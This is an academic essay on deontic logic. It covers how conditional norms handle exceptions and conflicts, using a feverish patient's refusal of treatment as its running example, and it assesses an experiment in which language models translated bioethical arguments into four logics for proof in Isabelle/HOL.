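A world violates a norm if the norm's condition is true there, what the norm requires is false, and no overriding norm's condition is true. One world is at least as good as another if the second violates every norm that the first violates. A world where someone is served asparagus and eats it with their fingers violates no norm, so it is as good as one where there is no asparagus and everyone uses a fork, and being served asparagus is no longer bad.

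But this ranking causes another problem if we still evaluate obligations at the best of all the worlds. Since those now include worlds where people eat asparagus with their fingers, O¬f is false. Allowing the exception has removed the general rule, which Parent calls the *drowning effect*. The same problem arises in an earlier account by James Delgrande. If someone eats soup with their fingers, we want to say that they have violated O¬f, but O¬f no longer holds. Prakken and Sergot had noticed a similar difficulty with regulations for holiday cottages. If there ought to be no fence, some nonmonotonic logics drop this obligation as soon as somebody builds one, which makes it hard to express that the fence is a violation.

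To prevent drowning, Parent also ranks worlds by how normal they are. The user supplies conditionals such as "normally, you are not served asparagus", and a world is less normal if it falsifies them. More specific conditionals take priority. If you normally eat asparagus at a certain restaurant, being there and not eating it is more abnormal than eating it, although eating it is also unusual. The same method would not work for obligations, because eating asparagus with your fingers would still violate the general rule and would be worse than not being served any.

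The truth condition uses both rankings:

O(B/A) is true if and only if one of the most normal A ∧ B-worlds is such that none of the most normal A ∧ ¬B-worlds is at least as good as it.

We evaluate O¬f by comparing the most normal worlds where you use a fork with the most normal worlds where you use your fingers. None of these worlds contains asparagus, so using your fingers is a violation in all of them, and O¬f is true. We evaluate O¬a by comparing worlds with and without asparagus. If you eat the asparagus with your fingers and put your napkin on your lap, you violate nothing, so no world without asparagus is better, and O¬a is false. The napkin rule still applies when you are served asparagus, but the rule against using your fingers does not.

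The same method works for the feverish patient. We add the conditional "normally, patients are competent" to the norms O(¬T/R) and O(T/R ∧ I). The general norm is true because, among the most normal worlds where the patient refuses, respecting the refusal is better than overriding it. The exception is true because, when the patient refuses in delirium, only withholding treatment violates a norm. O(¬I/R) is false because a world where the patient refuses in delirium and is treated violates neither norm.

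O(¬T/R) depends here on the normality conditional, "normally, patients are competent". On a ward where most patients are delirious, that conditional would be false as a statistical claim, and without it O(¬T/R) is false, although the proportion of delirious patients has no bearing on whether a competent refusal counts against treatment. We could avoid this by writing competence into the condition of the general norm, but the second ranking was supposed to make such exceptions unnecessary.

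### When neither norm is more specific

The conflict we started with is harder. The condition of O(T/W) is that the treatment would save the patient's life, and the condition of O(¬T/R) is that the patient refuses it. Neither condition entails the other, so neither norm overrides the other.

Without normality conditionals, a world where W and R are both true violates O(¬T/R) if the patient is treated and O(T/W) if not. Neither set of violations includes the other, so neither kind of world is at least as good as the other. By Parent's truth condition, O(T/W ∧ R) and O(¬T/W ∧ R) are then both true, and the conflict is left unresolved.

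At least the conflict does not explode. For every world where somebody repaints the ward, there is an equally good one where the patient's treatment is the same and nobody does, so O(U/W ∧ R) is false. In this respect the framework follows Lou Goble, who has defended a truth condition designed to tolerate conflicts. In the absence of normality conditionals, Parent's condition reduces to it:

O(B/A) is true if and only if there is an A ∧ B-world such that, among the worlds at least as good as it, every A-world is a B-world.

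Unlike the best-worlds condition, Goble's condition requires only that B hold from some point upwards along one path through the ranking. If world 3 and world 4 are incomparable, a path through world 3 makes treatment obligatory and a path through world 4 makes withholding it obligatory. No single path has the patient both treated and untreated, so there is no obligation to do both. Goble's logic therefore gives up the principle that two obligations combine into an obligation to do both, and the principle that whatever is obligatory under a condition is also permitted under it.

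Someone who does not believe in conflicting obligations could keep the best-worlds condition with Parent's ranking of worlds by violations. Worlds 3 and 4 are then both among the best worlds where W and R are true, so neither treatment nor withholding it is obligatory. Parent proves that this version agrees with constrained input/output logic, which treats conditional norms as rules that produce obligations from facts. If the rules produce incompatible obligations, an obligation survives only if it results from every way of restoring consistency that discards no more rules than necessary. For our patient, one way results in T and the other in ¬T, so neither obligation survives.

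In Parent's translation, a rule's condition also includes the negation of the condition of each norm that overrides it. The norm about refusals becomes "if the patient refuses, and it is not the case that they refuse while incompetent, they ought not to get the treatment". The user writes the general norm and its exception separately, and the translation combines them.

One could try to resolve the original conflict by adding a more specific norm, O(T/W ∧ R), which would override the norm about refusals and make treatment obligatory. But O(¬T/W ∧ R) is just as specific and would yield the opposite verdict. Choosing between them requires deciding whether saving a life outweighs respecting a refusal. Specificity only determines which norm to follow after someone has made that decision and written it down as a norm. Parent leaves priorities among norms to future work, since it is unclear how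 to relate them to the ranking of worlds. Automating the nonmonotonic framework in Isabelle is another open problem.

### Reasoning with obligations that conflict

A drawback of tolerating conflicts is that, in Goble's logic, "Smith ought to serve" does not follow from "Smith ought to fight or serve" and "Smith ought not to fight." Suppose there are two incomparable worlds. Smith fights in the first, and he neither fights nor serves in the second. By the first world, he ought to fight or serve, and by the second, he ought not to fight. But he serves in neither world, so it is false that he ought to serve.

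Nair, in *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations*, argues that every logic that tolerates conflicts has to pay a price of this kind. The argument uses two patterns of inference:

- from OA to O(A ∨ B)
- from O(A ∨ B) and O¬A to OB

The first pattern is a special case of closure, and Smith's case is an example of the second. If both patterns are valid, a single conflict explodes, much as the conflict about meeting Sam did. By the first pattern, OT gives O(T ∨ U), and by the second, O(T ∨ U) and O¬T together give OU, for any U.

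Combining the patterns requires two structural principles, monotonicity and *cut*. Cut lets us use a conclusion we have already derived as a premise. Nair holds that logical consequence must satisfy both principles because logical consequence guarantees that a conclusion is true if the premises are. So no deontic logic with this kind of consequence can validate both patterns and avoid explosion.

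This does not show that one of the patterns is bad reasoning. If a reliable witness tells us that John smokes, we reason well when we conclude that he does, although the witness could be wrong. We could make this inference valid by adding the premise that reliable witnesses always tell the truth, but that premise is false, and nobody who draws the conclusion believes it. Similarly, a user who wants to check an ethical argument with a prover has to make the argument valid, and the premise added to do so may be one that nobody accepts.

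Nair's alternative starts from the idea that reasons explain obligations. A reason is undefeated if it is not worse than any reason incompatible with it. If one can't perform all the acts supported by undefeated reasons together, Nair forms the largest consistent sets of these acts, meaning those to which no other such act can be added without inconsistency. One ought to do whatever follows from at least one of these sets. The definition is a simplified version of Horty's account and is equivalent to a theory that Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1973.

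If W and R give undefeated reasons for T and ¬T, the largest consistent sets are {T} and {¬T}. So one ought to treat the patient and one ought not to, but it doesn't follow that one ought to repaint the ward. If there is also a reason to inform the family, informing them belongs to both sets, so the conflict about treatment doesn't affect it. For Smith, "fight or serve" and "don't fight" are consistent, so they form a single set, and he ought to serve.

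Nair proposes that we reason well from obligations when we treat them as things we have good reasons to do. The premises OT and O¬T then allow us to infer O(T ∨ U), which follows from {T}, but not OU. If O(T ∨ U) had been a third premise, one of the largest consistent sets would have been {¬T, T ∨ U}, and OU would have followed. So cut fails, and it matters whether O(T ∨ U) is a premise or a conclusion. Suppose the law independently requires that the patient be treated or the ward repainted. Then there is some reason to repaint the ward if nobody treats the patient. There is no such reason if we merely inferred the disjunction from the reason to treat.

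Parent's framework behaves the same way. It yields O(T ∨ U) but not OU when the list of norms contains only OT and O¬T. If O(T ∨ U) is added to the list, OU follows, because repainting the ward while leaving the patient untreated now violates only OT. A prover for either account must therefore record which obligations came from the original norms if it adds derived obligations to its premises, as provers ordinarily do with lemmas.

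## Four logics tested on 103 cases

A logician chose the formulas in the example of the feverish patient. In Farjami and colleagues' experiment, a language model chose the formulas, and a theorem prover then checked whether the verdict followed from them.

The method comes from earlier work on simpler moral arguments. In *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5-turbo to explain what is wrong with acts such as crushing a frog. The model translated its explanation into rules for a solver based on Prolog, a programming language built on logical rules. The researchers had written the moral principles in advance, including the rule that physical harm to an animal violates the norm of care. An explanation counted as valid if the solver derived the violation the model had named. Otherwise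 the model kept the sentences the solver had used, added premises that seemed to be missing and tried again. After three rounds, 65.1% of the explanations for 166 easier statements and 55.2% of those for 145 harder ones were valid, compared with 22.9% and 10.3% for ordinary step-by-step prompting.

These principles worked as general bridge axioms, but they allowed no exceptions, and the solver never had to weigh one consideration against another. A valid explanation could also name the wrong violation. After three rounds, the system averaged 58.1 out of 100 for identifying violations, while humans averaged 84.2.

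A few months later, *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024) replaced Prolog with Isabelle/HOL and event-based formulas. In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025), Quan, Valentino and colleagues added further checks. Farjami and colleagues extended that version to other logics.

### From sentences to a proof

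Each case has premises, a conclusion and an explanation of how the premises lead to the conclusion. For the feverish patient, the explanation is the two opposing reasons and the undercut.

The pipeline then works as follows.

1. The language model analyses the grammar of the sentences and translates them into the chosen logic. The premises and the explanation become axioms, and the conclusion becomes the theorem to prove.
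2. Isabelle/HOL checks that the formulas are well formed and that the axioms are consistent. The 2025 version tests consistency by trying to prove "False" from the axioms.
3. Isabelle looks for a proof, using a tool called Sledgehammer that passes the problem to several automatic provers. If they all fail, the model sketches a proof and the provers attempt its steps one at a time.
4. If a step fails, the model receives it as feedback and revises the explanation, and the process starts again.

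Farjami and colleagues allowed up to three revisions, compared with ten in the 2025 version. The model revises the explanation as well as its translation, so the final proof may depend on a sentence that was not in the original case.

LogiKEy is a method for defining other logics inside higher-order logic, which lets the same provers work on all four logics. Each logic has its own file, and changing the logic means loading a different one. In the KD file, for instance, a sentence is a property that each world has or lacks. Farjami and colleagues used the same prompts for analysing grammar throughout, but adapted the prompts for translation, repair and proof construction to each logic.

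### The cases

The 103 test cases form a dataset called BENR (Bioethical Explanations and Normative Reasoning). Farjami and colleagues adapted fifteen of them from two earlier datasets.

Forty-seven cases come from bioethics. In twelve, only one reason is relevant, and the difficulty is deriving it from a principle. Three concern undercutting, as in the case of the feverish patient. In nine, a single principle gives conflicting reasons, for instance when a doctor cannot help everyone. Ten involve conflicts between different principles. The last thirteen are euthanasia scenarios, meant to be closer in complexity to real decisions.

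The other 56 cases test patterns that also occur outside ethics. Five need only classical logic. Ten depend on recognising that two expressions mean the same thing, such as "killing is wrong" and "one shall not kill". Seventeen require making a default assumption or recognising that some fact is a reason. The remaining 24 concern modalities, including factual detachment, deontic detachment and the step from obligation to permission.

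For the feverish patient, the model used a predicate for reasons in first-order logic, constants in KD and conditional norms in DDL_CJ. In DDLE it began with a conditional norm, O(T/W), but replaced it with a constant during the repairs. Only the DDL_CJ version led to a proof, after a repair added another conditional norm.

### Results

The table gives the number of cases with a successful proof, first for GPT-4o and then for DeepSeek. Farjami and colleagues report percentages, which convert into whole numbers of cases.

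| | First-order logic | KD | DDLE | DDL_CJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic (5 cases) | 4 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 3 / 4 |
| Common sense (10) | 8 / 9 | 5 / 7 | 6 / 7 | 5 / 4 |
| Default reasoning (17) | 12 / 9 | 13 / 14 | 11 / 10 | 15 / 9 |
| Modalities (24) | 11 / 14 | 22 / 21 | 14 / 15 | 15 / 15 |
| Bioethics (47) | 6 / 7 | 36 / 32 | 18 / 25 | 39 / 31 |
| Bioethics, % | 12.77 / 14.89 | 76.60 / 68.09 | 38.30 / 53.19 | 82.98 / 65.96 |
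| All cases (103) | 41 / 44 | 80 / 79 | 53 / 62 | 77 / 63 |
| All cases, % | 39.81 / 42.72 | 77.67 / 76.70 | 51.46 / 60.19 | 74.76 / 61.17 |
| Syntax errors, % | 2.90 / 3.90 | 1.90 / 7.80 | 12.60 / 16.50 | 5.80 / 19.40 |
| Average time per success, seconds | 103.74 / 108.99 | 58.83 / 65.25 | 65.34 / 69.45 | 49.80 / 60.18 |

KD did best overall with both models, and first-order logic did worst. But first-order logic was weak mostly on the bioethics cases. On the other 56 cases, it had as many successes as DDLE, 35 with GPT-4o and 37 with DeepSeek. With DeepSeek, it also beat DDL_CJ by five cases. It led on common sense too, though only by two cases out of ten.

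KD's overall lead over DDL_CJ with GPT-4o comes from the modality cases, where it had seven more successes. One would expect KD to do well on these cases because its axioms and definitions supply many of the inferences. None of DeepSeek's 21 successes on the modality cases required revising the explanation.

Even the best language models tested in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) were often inconsistent about the simple step from "obligatory" to "permitted" and the equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". The wording may explain some of this inconsistency. In one test item, the inference is from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health", and "can choose" suggests that one may also choose not to. Still, someone using KD can leave this step to the prover.

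The bioethics cases are the most relevant to the encoding of reasons. On these, KD had three fewer successes than DDL_CJ with GPT-4o and one more with DeepSeek. Both differences could easily be due to chance. If a coin toss decided every case on which the two logics disagreed, a gap of at least three would occur at least a quarter of the time. The gap between KD and first-order logic was 30 cases with GPT-4o and 25 with DeepSeek, which is far too large to be explained this way.

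If the KD translations generally represented reasons as constants, as they did for the feverish patient, then KD did about as well as DDL_CJ without writing reasons as conditional norms. The results would then support building an obligation operator into the logic more than they support writing reasons as conditional norms. However, Farjami and colleagues describe the translations of only one case in detail. KD has no two-place operator, so the model could not write O(T/W), but in other cases it could have expressed a conditional norm as W → OT.

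An obligation operator is not enough by itself, however. DDLE has one too, but with GPT-4o it had only half as many bioethics successes as KD. This may be because DDLE has an obvious way to write a conditional obligation, O(T/W), from which the prover usually cannot detach an obligation. In KD the model has to use the ordinary "if … then", which allows detachment.

Syntax errors also explain part of the gap. DeepSeek's syntax error percentages correspond to 20 cases in DDL_CJ, 17 in DDLE and 8 in KD. If all of these ended in failure, they account for 12 of the 16 cases by which DDL_CJ trailed KD overall. First-order logic with GPT-4o had 62 failures but only three syntax errors, so the formulas were nearly always well formed, but the prover still could not derive the conclusion.

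The solving times are averages over successes only, which makes them less informative. DDL_CJ was fastest and first-order logic slowest, but their averages cover different cases. For bioethics, the first-order average of about 130 seconds comes from just six or seven proofs per model.

### Other differences between the logics

The experiment varied the detail of the formulas as well as the logic. The first-order prompts asked for event-based formulas, while the KD prompt told the model to use a single letter for each action and to ignore tense. In KD, "You must stop the car" becomes Op, where p stands for "you stop the car". The first-order version has to represent an event of stopping, an agent and a car, and a proof can succeed only if the formulas for other sentences represent these in a compatible way. A failure in first-order logic may therefore have nothing to do with how it represents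 reasons or obligations.

Such formulas can work well when the arguments are short. With GPT-4o and up to ten revisions, Quan and colleagues (2025) verified 89% of a sample of everyday inferences from the e-SNLI dataset. The figure fell to 79% and 56% on two datasets that need longer chains of reasoning about science. It fell even though those arguments are not about obligation, so the low first-order score on bioethics may partly reflect the length of the explanations.

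The different prompts could also have had a large effect. In *DEONTICBENCH*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to answer questions about tax law, immigration, housing and airline policies, either directly or by writing Prolog programs. On hard questions about baggage fees, GPT-5.2 writing Prolog got 2.5% right with instructions alone and 77.9% when the prompt included worked examples. This difference is larger than that between any two logics in the BENR results, so a somewhat better set of examples for one logic could change the ranking.

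The best logic for bioethics depends on whether GPT-4o or the DeepSeek model does the translating. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently again. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) let models search a statute with software tools instead of giving them the whole text at once. On tax calculations, this raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 30% to 60% but lowered that of the smaller Qwen3.5-35B from 34% to 11%.

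Syntax errors have become less of a problem. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to translate e-SNLI arguments for Isabelle/HOL and revised the translations in several rounds. Isabelle accepted 99.7% of the results as well formed, which did not require a finished proof, but a language model judged only about 63% of them faithful to the original. If newer models make as few syntax errors in DDL_CJ, its disadvantage with DeepSeek might largely disappear.

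In BENR, success means that Isabelle proved the conclusion from the translated premises and any the model added, whether or not the translation was faithful. The consistency check is stricter for KD than for DDL_CJ. It can reject a KD translation that yields conflicting obligations, but in DDL_CJ such a conflict can pass the check and make everything possible obligatory, including the verdict to be proved. A success in DDL_CJ on one of the 19 conflict cases could therefore result from the unresolved conflict.

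### How to isolate the encoding

Farjami and colleagues said they would release BENR on publication. Their paper, which they describe as work in progress, is still in its first version, from January 2026. No public copy of the dataset seems to have appeared since, nor any replication with newer models. *DEONTICBENCH* is much larger, with 6,232 tasks, but its questions are about applying written rules, and it does not compare ways of representing reasons.

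*Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) compared formal languages on the same problems and reports that language models reasoned more accurately when they translated the problems into first-order logic than into logic programming languages. A longer version of the paper reports that the share of translations the solver could run hardly changed, so the choice of language mainly affected whether the answers were right. But comparing whole languages cannot isolate the effect of how reasons are encoded, because too much else changes with the language.

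A better comparison would stay within one logic. In DDL_CJ, one version of each case could contain the conditional norm O(T/W), and another could contain Reason(w, t) with a general bridge axiom, supplied in advance, that leads from a reason to an actual obligation. Both versions would use the same translations of W, R, I and T, the same facts about what is fixed, and the same rule for handling opposing reasons. The model would not be allowed to revise the explanation, since it might add the missing link itself. Any difference in the number of proofs would then come from the encoding.

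A second comparison could test the effect of a built-in operator. The first-order version would use plain predicates instead of events and include the axiom that whatever is obligatory is permitted. If it then performed as well as KD, events or missing axioms would explain most of the gap in the original experiment.

Both comparisons would need cases in which the conclusion should *not* follow. BENR tests whether the prover can derive conclusions that the explanations are supposed to support, so a translation that made everything obligatory would get a perfect score unless it failed the consistency check. One could pair the feverish patient with a competent patient whose refusal outweighs the benefit, and count a proof of "you ought to give this treatment" as an error. The conditional norm O(T/W) might fail this test in DDL_CJ, where it can yield OₐT for the competent patient too.

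## Undercut reasons and the exceptions added by hand

The patient's delirium should cancel the refusal's support for withholding treatment. But all four logics in the experiment are monotonic, so adding the delirium as a premise cannot cancel it. In DDL_CJ, for example, O(¬T/R) yields Oₐ¬T once the refusal is fixed and treatment is still open. The same derivation still works if we add that the incompetence is also fixed.

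In DDLE, adding I as a premise still removes no conclusion, even though O(¬T/R) does not imply O(¬T/R ∧ I). The missing implication concerns which conditional obligations follow from which others.

We can therefore represent an undercut only by changing the premises. We can rewrite the premise about refusals to exclude delirious ones, or add a premise that favours treatment, which leaves the refusal's support in place.

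### Four repairs

In all four logics, GPT-4o's first attempt at a proof failed, and the model then wrote a new sentence to close the gap. Farjami and colleagues report these sentences, which amount to the following:

- **First-order logic:** The refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, unless the patient made it without mental competence.
- **DDLE:** If a refusal does not express an autonomous decision, it gives no valid reason to withhold treatment.
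- **KD:** If the life-saving benefit is the primary consideration and something undercuts the reason not to treat, one ought to treat.
- **DDL_CJ:** When a refusal is not autonomous, the obligation to promote wellbeing by giving life-saving treatment takes precedence.

The first two concern the step from facts to reasons, and the last two concern the step from reasons to a verdict.

We can write the first-order sentence as ¬Obtains(i) → ReasonAgainst(r, t). When the patient is incompetent, this conditional is true whether or not the refusal is a reason against treatment, so we can derive neither ReasonAgainst(r, t) nor its negation. On a stricter reading of "unless", the refusal is a reason if and only if the patient is competent, so we can derive ¬ReasonAgainst(r, t). But Ought(t) still does not follow without a bridge axiom. The DDLE repair has the same gap, since the model ended up representing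 reasons there as constants. The KD sentence, (B ∧ U) → OT, has an obligation as its consequent, but we need B and U as premises to derive it.

The model wrote the DDL_CJ sentence as O(T/I), and this was the only repair that led to a proof. If the incompetence is fixed and treatment is still open, factual detachment gives OₐT. In principle the repair was unnecessary, since O(T/W) gives the same result when W is fixed, but perhaps the translation did not include W as a fixed fact. The repair also doesn't undercut anything, since O(¬T/R) is still among the premises.

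Farjami and colleagues caution that each repair is only one possible way to complete the proof, and that they did not check whether a person would find it natural.

### Three tests for an ad hoc patch

Calling a patch ad hoc can mean several things, which we can separate by asking three questions:

1. Does it cover only this case?
2. Do we have to rewrite it when a new defeater appears?
3. Does it assume the verdict?

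*Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy 2003) discusses the first two in connection with a puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A program that only prints the answer solves the puzzle, but readers will complain that it cheats. McCarthy therefore demands a program that can solve every problem in a suitable set.

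A formalism is *elaboration tolerant* to the extent that we can easily modify it to take in new information, ideally just by adding sentences. Suppose one of the missionaries is Jesus, who can walk on water. In English, we can add this with one more sentence. But if an axiom limits each crossing to one or two people, someone has to edit that axiom to exclude Jesus from the count, which McCarthy calls "education by brain surgery".

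The third test needs care because the premises of any valid argument together guarantee its conclusion. Here, a patch counts as assuming the verdict if it yields the verdict from the bare facts of the case, without any of the reasons that were supposed to explain it. O(T/I) does this because, together with the patient's incompetence, it makes treatment obligatory whether or not treatment would save the patient's life. The KD repair comes close, since calling the benefit the "primary consideration" is nearly the same as claiming that it prevails. The other two repairs do not mention obligation, and someone could accept either and still deny that one ought to treat.

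The first test can give different answers depending on whether we apply it to the English wording or to the formula. In English, the DDLE and DDL_CJ repairs cover refusals in general, but T and I are propositional constants, so O(T/I) concerns one patient and one treatment. The first-order repair mentions only this patient's refusal, though in first-order logic we could use a quantifier to cover every refusal.

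For the second test, suppose we learn that a relative threatened the patient into refusing. The first-order repair now needs a longer "unless" clause. The DDLE repair needs no change if we add that a coerced refusal does not express an autonomous decision, and neither does the KD repair if we add that coercion undercuts the refusal. O(T/I) also needs no change here. But if we learned that the treatment would blind the patient, and thought blindness a good enough reason not to treat, we would have to rewrite O(T/I), because condition 5(e) extends it to incompetent patients whom the treatment would blind.

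| Repair | Only this case? | Rewrite for a new defeater? | Assumes the verdict? | Proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | as worded, but a quantifier would help | yes, for each new way to cancel a refusal | no | no |
| DDLE | not in English, but yes as a constant | no | no | no |
| KD | yes | no, but we may have to give up B | nearly | no |
| DDL_CJ | not in English, but yes as O(T/I) | yes, if the defeater counts against treating | yes | yes |

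The only repair that led to a proof does worst on these tests. The DDLE repair does best, at least in English, but it does not complete the step to the verdict.

### An earlier refusal

Now suppose the doctor finds a document that the patient signed while competent, refusing this treatment. We write E for this fact, and e when we need a name for it. Suppose also that the delirium does not cancel the earlier refusal, and that this refusal outweighs the life-saving benefit. The verdict should then change from treating to not treating.

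To see how much work this takes, we need premises in each logic that yield the original verdict:

- In first-order logic, we start with the outweighing axiom, a matching axiom that forbids an act if a reason against it outweighs every reason for it, and a completeness premise for each side. The patient's incompetence stops the feverish refusal, r, from being a reason.
- In KD, we start with (B ∧ U) → OT, B and U.
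- In DDLE, we start with O(T/W ∧ R ∧ I), and W, R and I are settled.
- In DDL_CJ, we start with O(T/W), O(¬T/R) and O(T/I), and W, R and I are fixed.

| Logic | Premises to change | Premises to add | Result if we only add |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 1: the list of opposing reasons | 3: e obtains, it is a reason against treating, and it outweighs w | contradiction |
| KD | 1: delete B | 2: E and E → O¬T | contradiction |
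| DDLE | 1: restrict the norm to patients without an earlier refusal | 2: E is settled, and O(¬T/W ∧ R ∧ I ∧ E) | everything is obligatory |
| DDL_CJ | 2: restrict O(T/W) and O(T/I) in the same way | 2: E is fixed, and O(¬T/E) | everything possible is obligatory |

The second column matters more than the totals. It cannot contain a zero, because removing the old verdict in a monotonic logic requires changing or deleting a premise. A patch can pass the second test only if it changes some other premise instead, as the patch in first-order logic changes the completeness premise. The last column also matters, because a consistency check would alert a user of first-order logic or KD who forgot to make the change, but not a user of DDLE or DDL_CJ.

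First-order logic has another advantage. Because r and e name different things, the delirium cancels one refusal without affecting the other. But O(T/I) depends on whether the patient is competent, so it applies to an incompetent patient regardless of what they signed before.

DDLE does better if we want only conditional verdicts and do not enter the facts as settled. We can then add O(¬T/W ∧ R ∧ I ∧ E) and leave O(T/W ∧ R ∧ I) unchanged. But no obligation detaches, and the exception becomes forbidden, as in the asparagus example, so the patient ought not to have signed the document.

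### Should the rule contain its exceptions?

One could argue that the exception for delirium belonged in the premise about refusals all along. In *Reason-Based Logic*, Hage and Verheij reject the corresponding view of legal rules. For example, thieves are punishable and John is a thief, but his theft happened too long ago to prosecute. If the rule means that every thief is punishable, it is false. One can defend the rule by saying it has a *hidden condition* and covers only thieves whose crimes are recent enough.

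Hage and Verheij's first objection is that treating the time limit as one more condition of the rule hides a difference in the burden of proof. A prosecutor has to prove the theft, but not that the time limit has not expired. Whoever wants to rely on the exception has to prove that it applies.

The same problem arises with the patient. If our premise is that a *competent* refusal is a reason not to treat, we can derive nothing from a refusal until someone has established that the patient is competent. Where the law presumes that adults are competent, this wrongly requires proof of competence rather than proof of incompetence.

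Their second objection is that nobody can list the exceptions in advance. To find the hidden conditions, we would have to know every case in which the rule applies, but we wanted to use the rule to decide those cases. One might reply that this confuses the validity of an argument with the process of reaching a legal decision. Hage and Verheij answer that formal logic helps us assess real arguments only if those arguments translate fairly directly into it, and a formal version full of hidden conditions no longer has the form of the original argument.

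Still, writing exceptions into the rule has some merit. If a delirious refusal was never a reason, "every refusal is a reason not to treat" is false, and a proof should not rest on a false premise. A rule with its exceptions written out might be true, and a critic can see which exception to attack. A broad term can also replace a list of exceptions, as "autonomous" does in the DDLE repair. "An autonomous refusal is a reason not to treat" is plausible even if we have not thought of every way a refusal can fail to be autonomous. This partly answers the second objection, but it does not answer the first, because somebody still has to prove that the refusal was autonomous.

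### Abnormality and minimisation

We can keep a placeholder for exceptions in the rule and still presume that there are none. For example:

∀x (Refusal(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → ReasonAgainst(x, t))

Here Ab(x) means that x is abnormal in some way that stops it from counting. We can then list the exceptions in separate axioms, such as one making delirious refusals abnormal. In classical logic, though, we would still have to show that a given case is not abnormal. In the standard example, given in TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017), "all birds that are not abnormal fly" and "Tweety is a bird" do not imply that Tweety flies, because Tweety could be abnormal. Similarly, we could not derive that an ordinary refusal counts against treatment.

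John McCarthy's method of *circumscription* supplies the missing step by considering only models in which as little as possible is abnormal. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy describes it as a way to formalise jumping to the conclusion that the only objects with a property are those known to have it. Our completeness premise was a very similar claim about the reasons against treating.

McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, gives a more general version. Let A(Ab, Z) be the conjunction of all our premises, where Z stands for the other predicates that we allow to vary. Circumscribing Ab gives a formula equivalent to

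A(Ab, Z) ∧ ¬∃Ab′ ∃Z′ (A(Ab′, Z′) ∧ Ab′ ⊂ Ab)

In words, the premises are true, and no reinterpretation of Ab and the predicates in Z would keep them true with only some of the present abnormalities.

McCarthy uses this to work out which birds can fly, and we can adapt the axioms to refusals. Being abnormal in one respect should not make a thing abnormal in every other respect, so McCarthy distinguishes *aspects* of each thing. We can use a separate predicate for each aspect.

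1. ∀x (¬Ab₁(x) → ¬ReasonAgainst(x, t)). Normally, a thing is not a reason against treating.
2. ∀x (Refusal(x) → Ab₁(x)). Refusals are exceptions to axiom 1.
3. ∀x (Refusal(x) ∧ ¬Ab₂(x) → ReasonAgainst(x, t)). Normally, a refusal is a reason against treating.
4. ∀x (Delirious(x) → Ab₂(x)). Delirious refusals are exceptions to axiom 3.
5. ∀x (Delirious(x) ∧ ¬Ab₃(x) → ¬ReasonAgainst(x, t)). Normally, a delirious refusal is not a reason against treating.

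Given that r is a delirious refusal, axioms 2 and 4 make it abnormal in the first two respects. Nothing makes it abnormal in the third, so by axiom 5 it is not a reason against treating. Nothing else is known to be a refusal, so by axiom 1 nothing else is a reason against treating. Ought(t) then follows from the no-opposition axiom, without a completeness premise.

When the doctor finds the earlier refusal, we add that e obtains and that it is a refusal made without delirium. By axiom 3, e is a reason against treating, so Ought(t) no longer follows, although we have changed none of the axioms. To derive that one ought *not* to treat, we would still have to add that the earlier refusal outweighs the benefit. McCarthy acknowledges that circumscription does not weigh evidence and suits cases where the information permits "snap decisions".

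Our conclusions depend on which predicates can vary. ReasonAgainst and Ought must vary, since they are what we want to find out about. Whether Delirious should vary is less obvious, and the choice determines who has the burden of proof. Suppose nobody has examined the patient. If Delirious can vary, the refusal counts, because treating it as delirious would add an abnormality that the premises do not require. If Delirious cannot vary, the refusal is delirious in some of the remaining models and not in others, so we cannot conclude that it counts.

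In a similar example from McCarthy, you hire someone to build a bird cage and they leave off the top. A judge would rule that you don't have to pay, even if you never said your bird could fly. But if the cage was for a penguin, the judge would expect you to have said so.

Choosing the predicates also allows new ad hoc decisions. McCarthy suggests recording the choice in a separate "policy" database, but calls this idea somewhat unsatisfactory.

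We could write the circumscription formula in Isabelle/HOL, but the prover would remain monotonic. The formula contains all the premises, so a program would have to regenerate it whenever we added a premise. Farjami and colleagues did not test any nonmonotonic logic.

Abnormality predicates do not by themselves prevent bad patches. In *ABD*, Batzoglou (2026) gave eleven language models 600 problems in which some objects in small abstract worlds violated a general rule. The models had to define "abnormal" so that the rule held in every world they had seen. They could have done this trivially by calling everything abnormal, so Batzoglou also counted the exceptions. Among the models that usually gave valid definitions, the strongest marked about 1 to 1.5 more objects per world as abnormal than a calculated minimum. On new worlds, this excess roughly doubled in two versions of the task. In the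 third version, where a definition had to work however the missing facts turned out, many definitions that had worked on the original worlds failed on new ones. One could test an exception about refusals the same way, on patients the model had not seen.

### Exceptions in answer-set programming

Answer-set programming builds the presumption into a form of negation. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, use rules of a kind that we can adapt as follows:

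```
reason_against(X) :- refusal(X), not exception(X).
exception(X) :- delirious(X).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and `not exception(X)` is true when the program cannot prove that X is an exception. A refusal therefore counts until someone shows that the patient was delirious when making it. A second kind of negation, `-delirious(X)`, is true only if the program can prove that the refusal was *not* delirious. If we put that in the first rule instead, whoever relies on the refusal has to prove that the patient was not delirious. To include the earlier refusal, we only need to add the fact `refusal(e)`.

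Gupta and colleagues write obligations as constraints. The line `:- not treat.` rejects every solution in which the program cannot derive that the patient gets the treatment. If we write `:- not treat, not c.`, the constraint lapses when c is true. This is convenient for exceptions, but Gupta and colleagues also use it for violations. In their version of Chisholm's puzzle, the obligation to go lapses if Jones does not go. The programmer has to give the two kinds of condition different names to distinguish a violated obligation from one that never applied. In an example about a borrowed car, one condition is called `fail_to_return_car`, a name that describes the violation.

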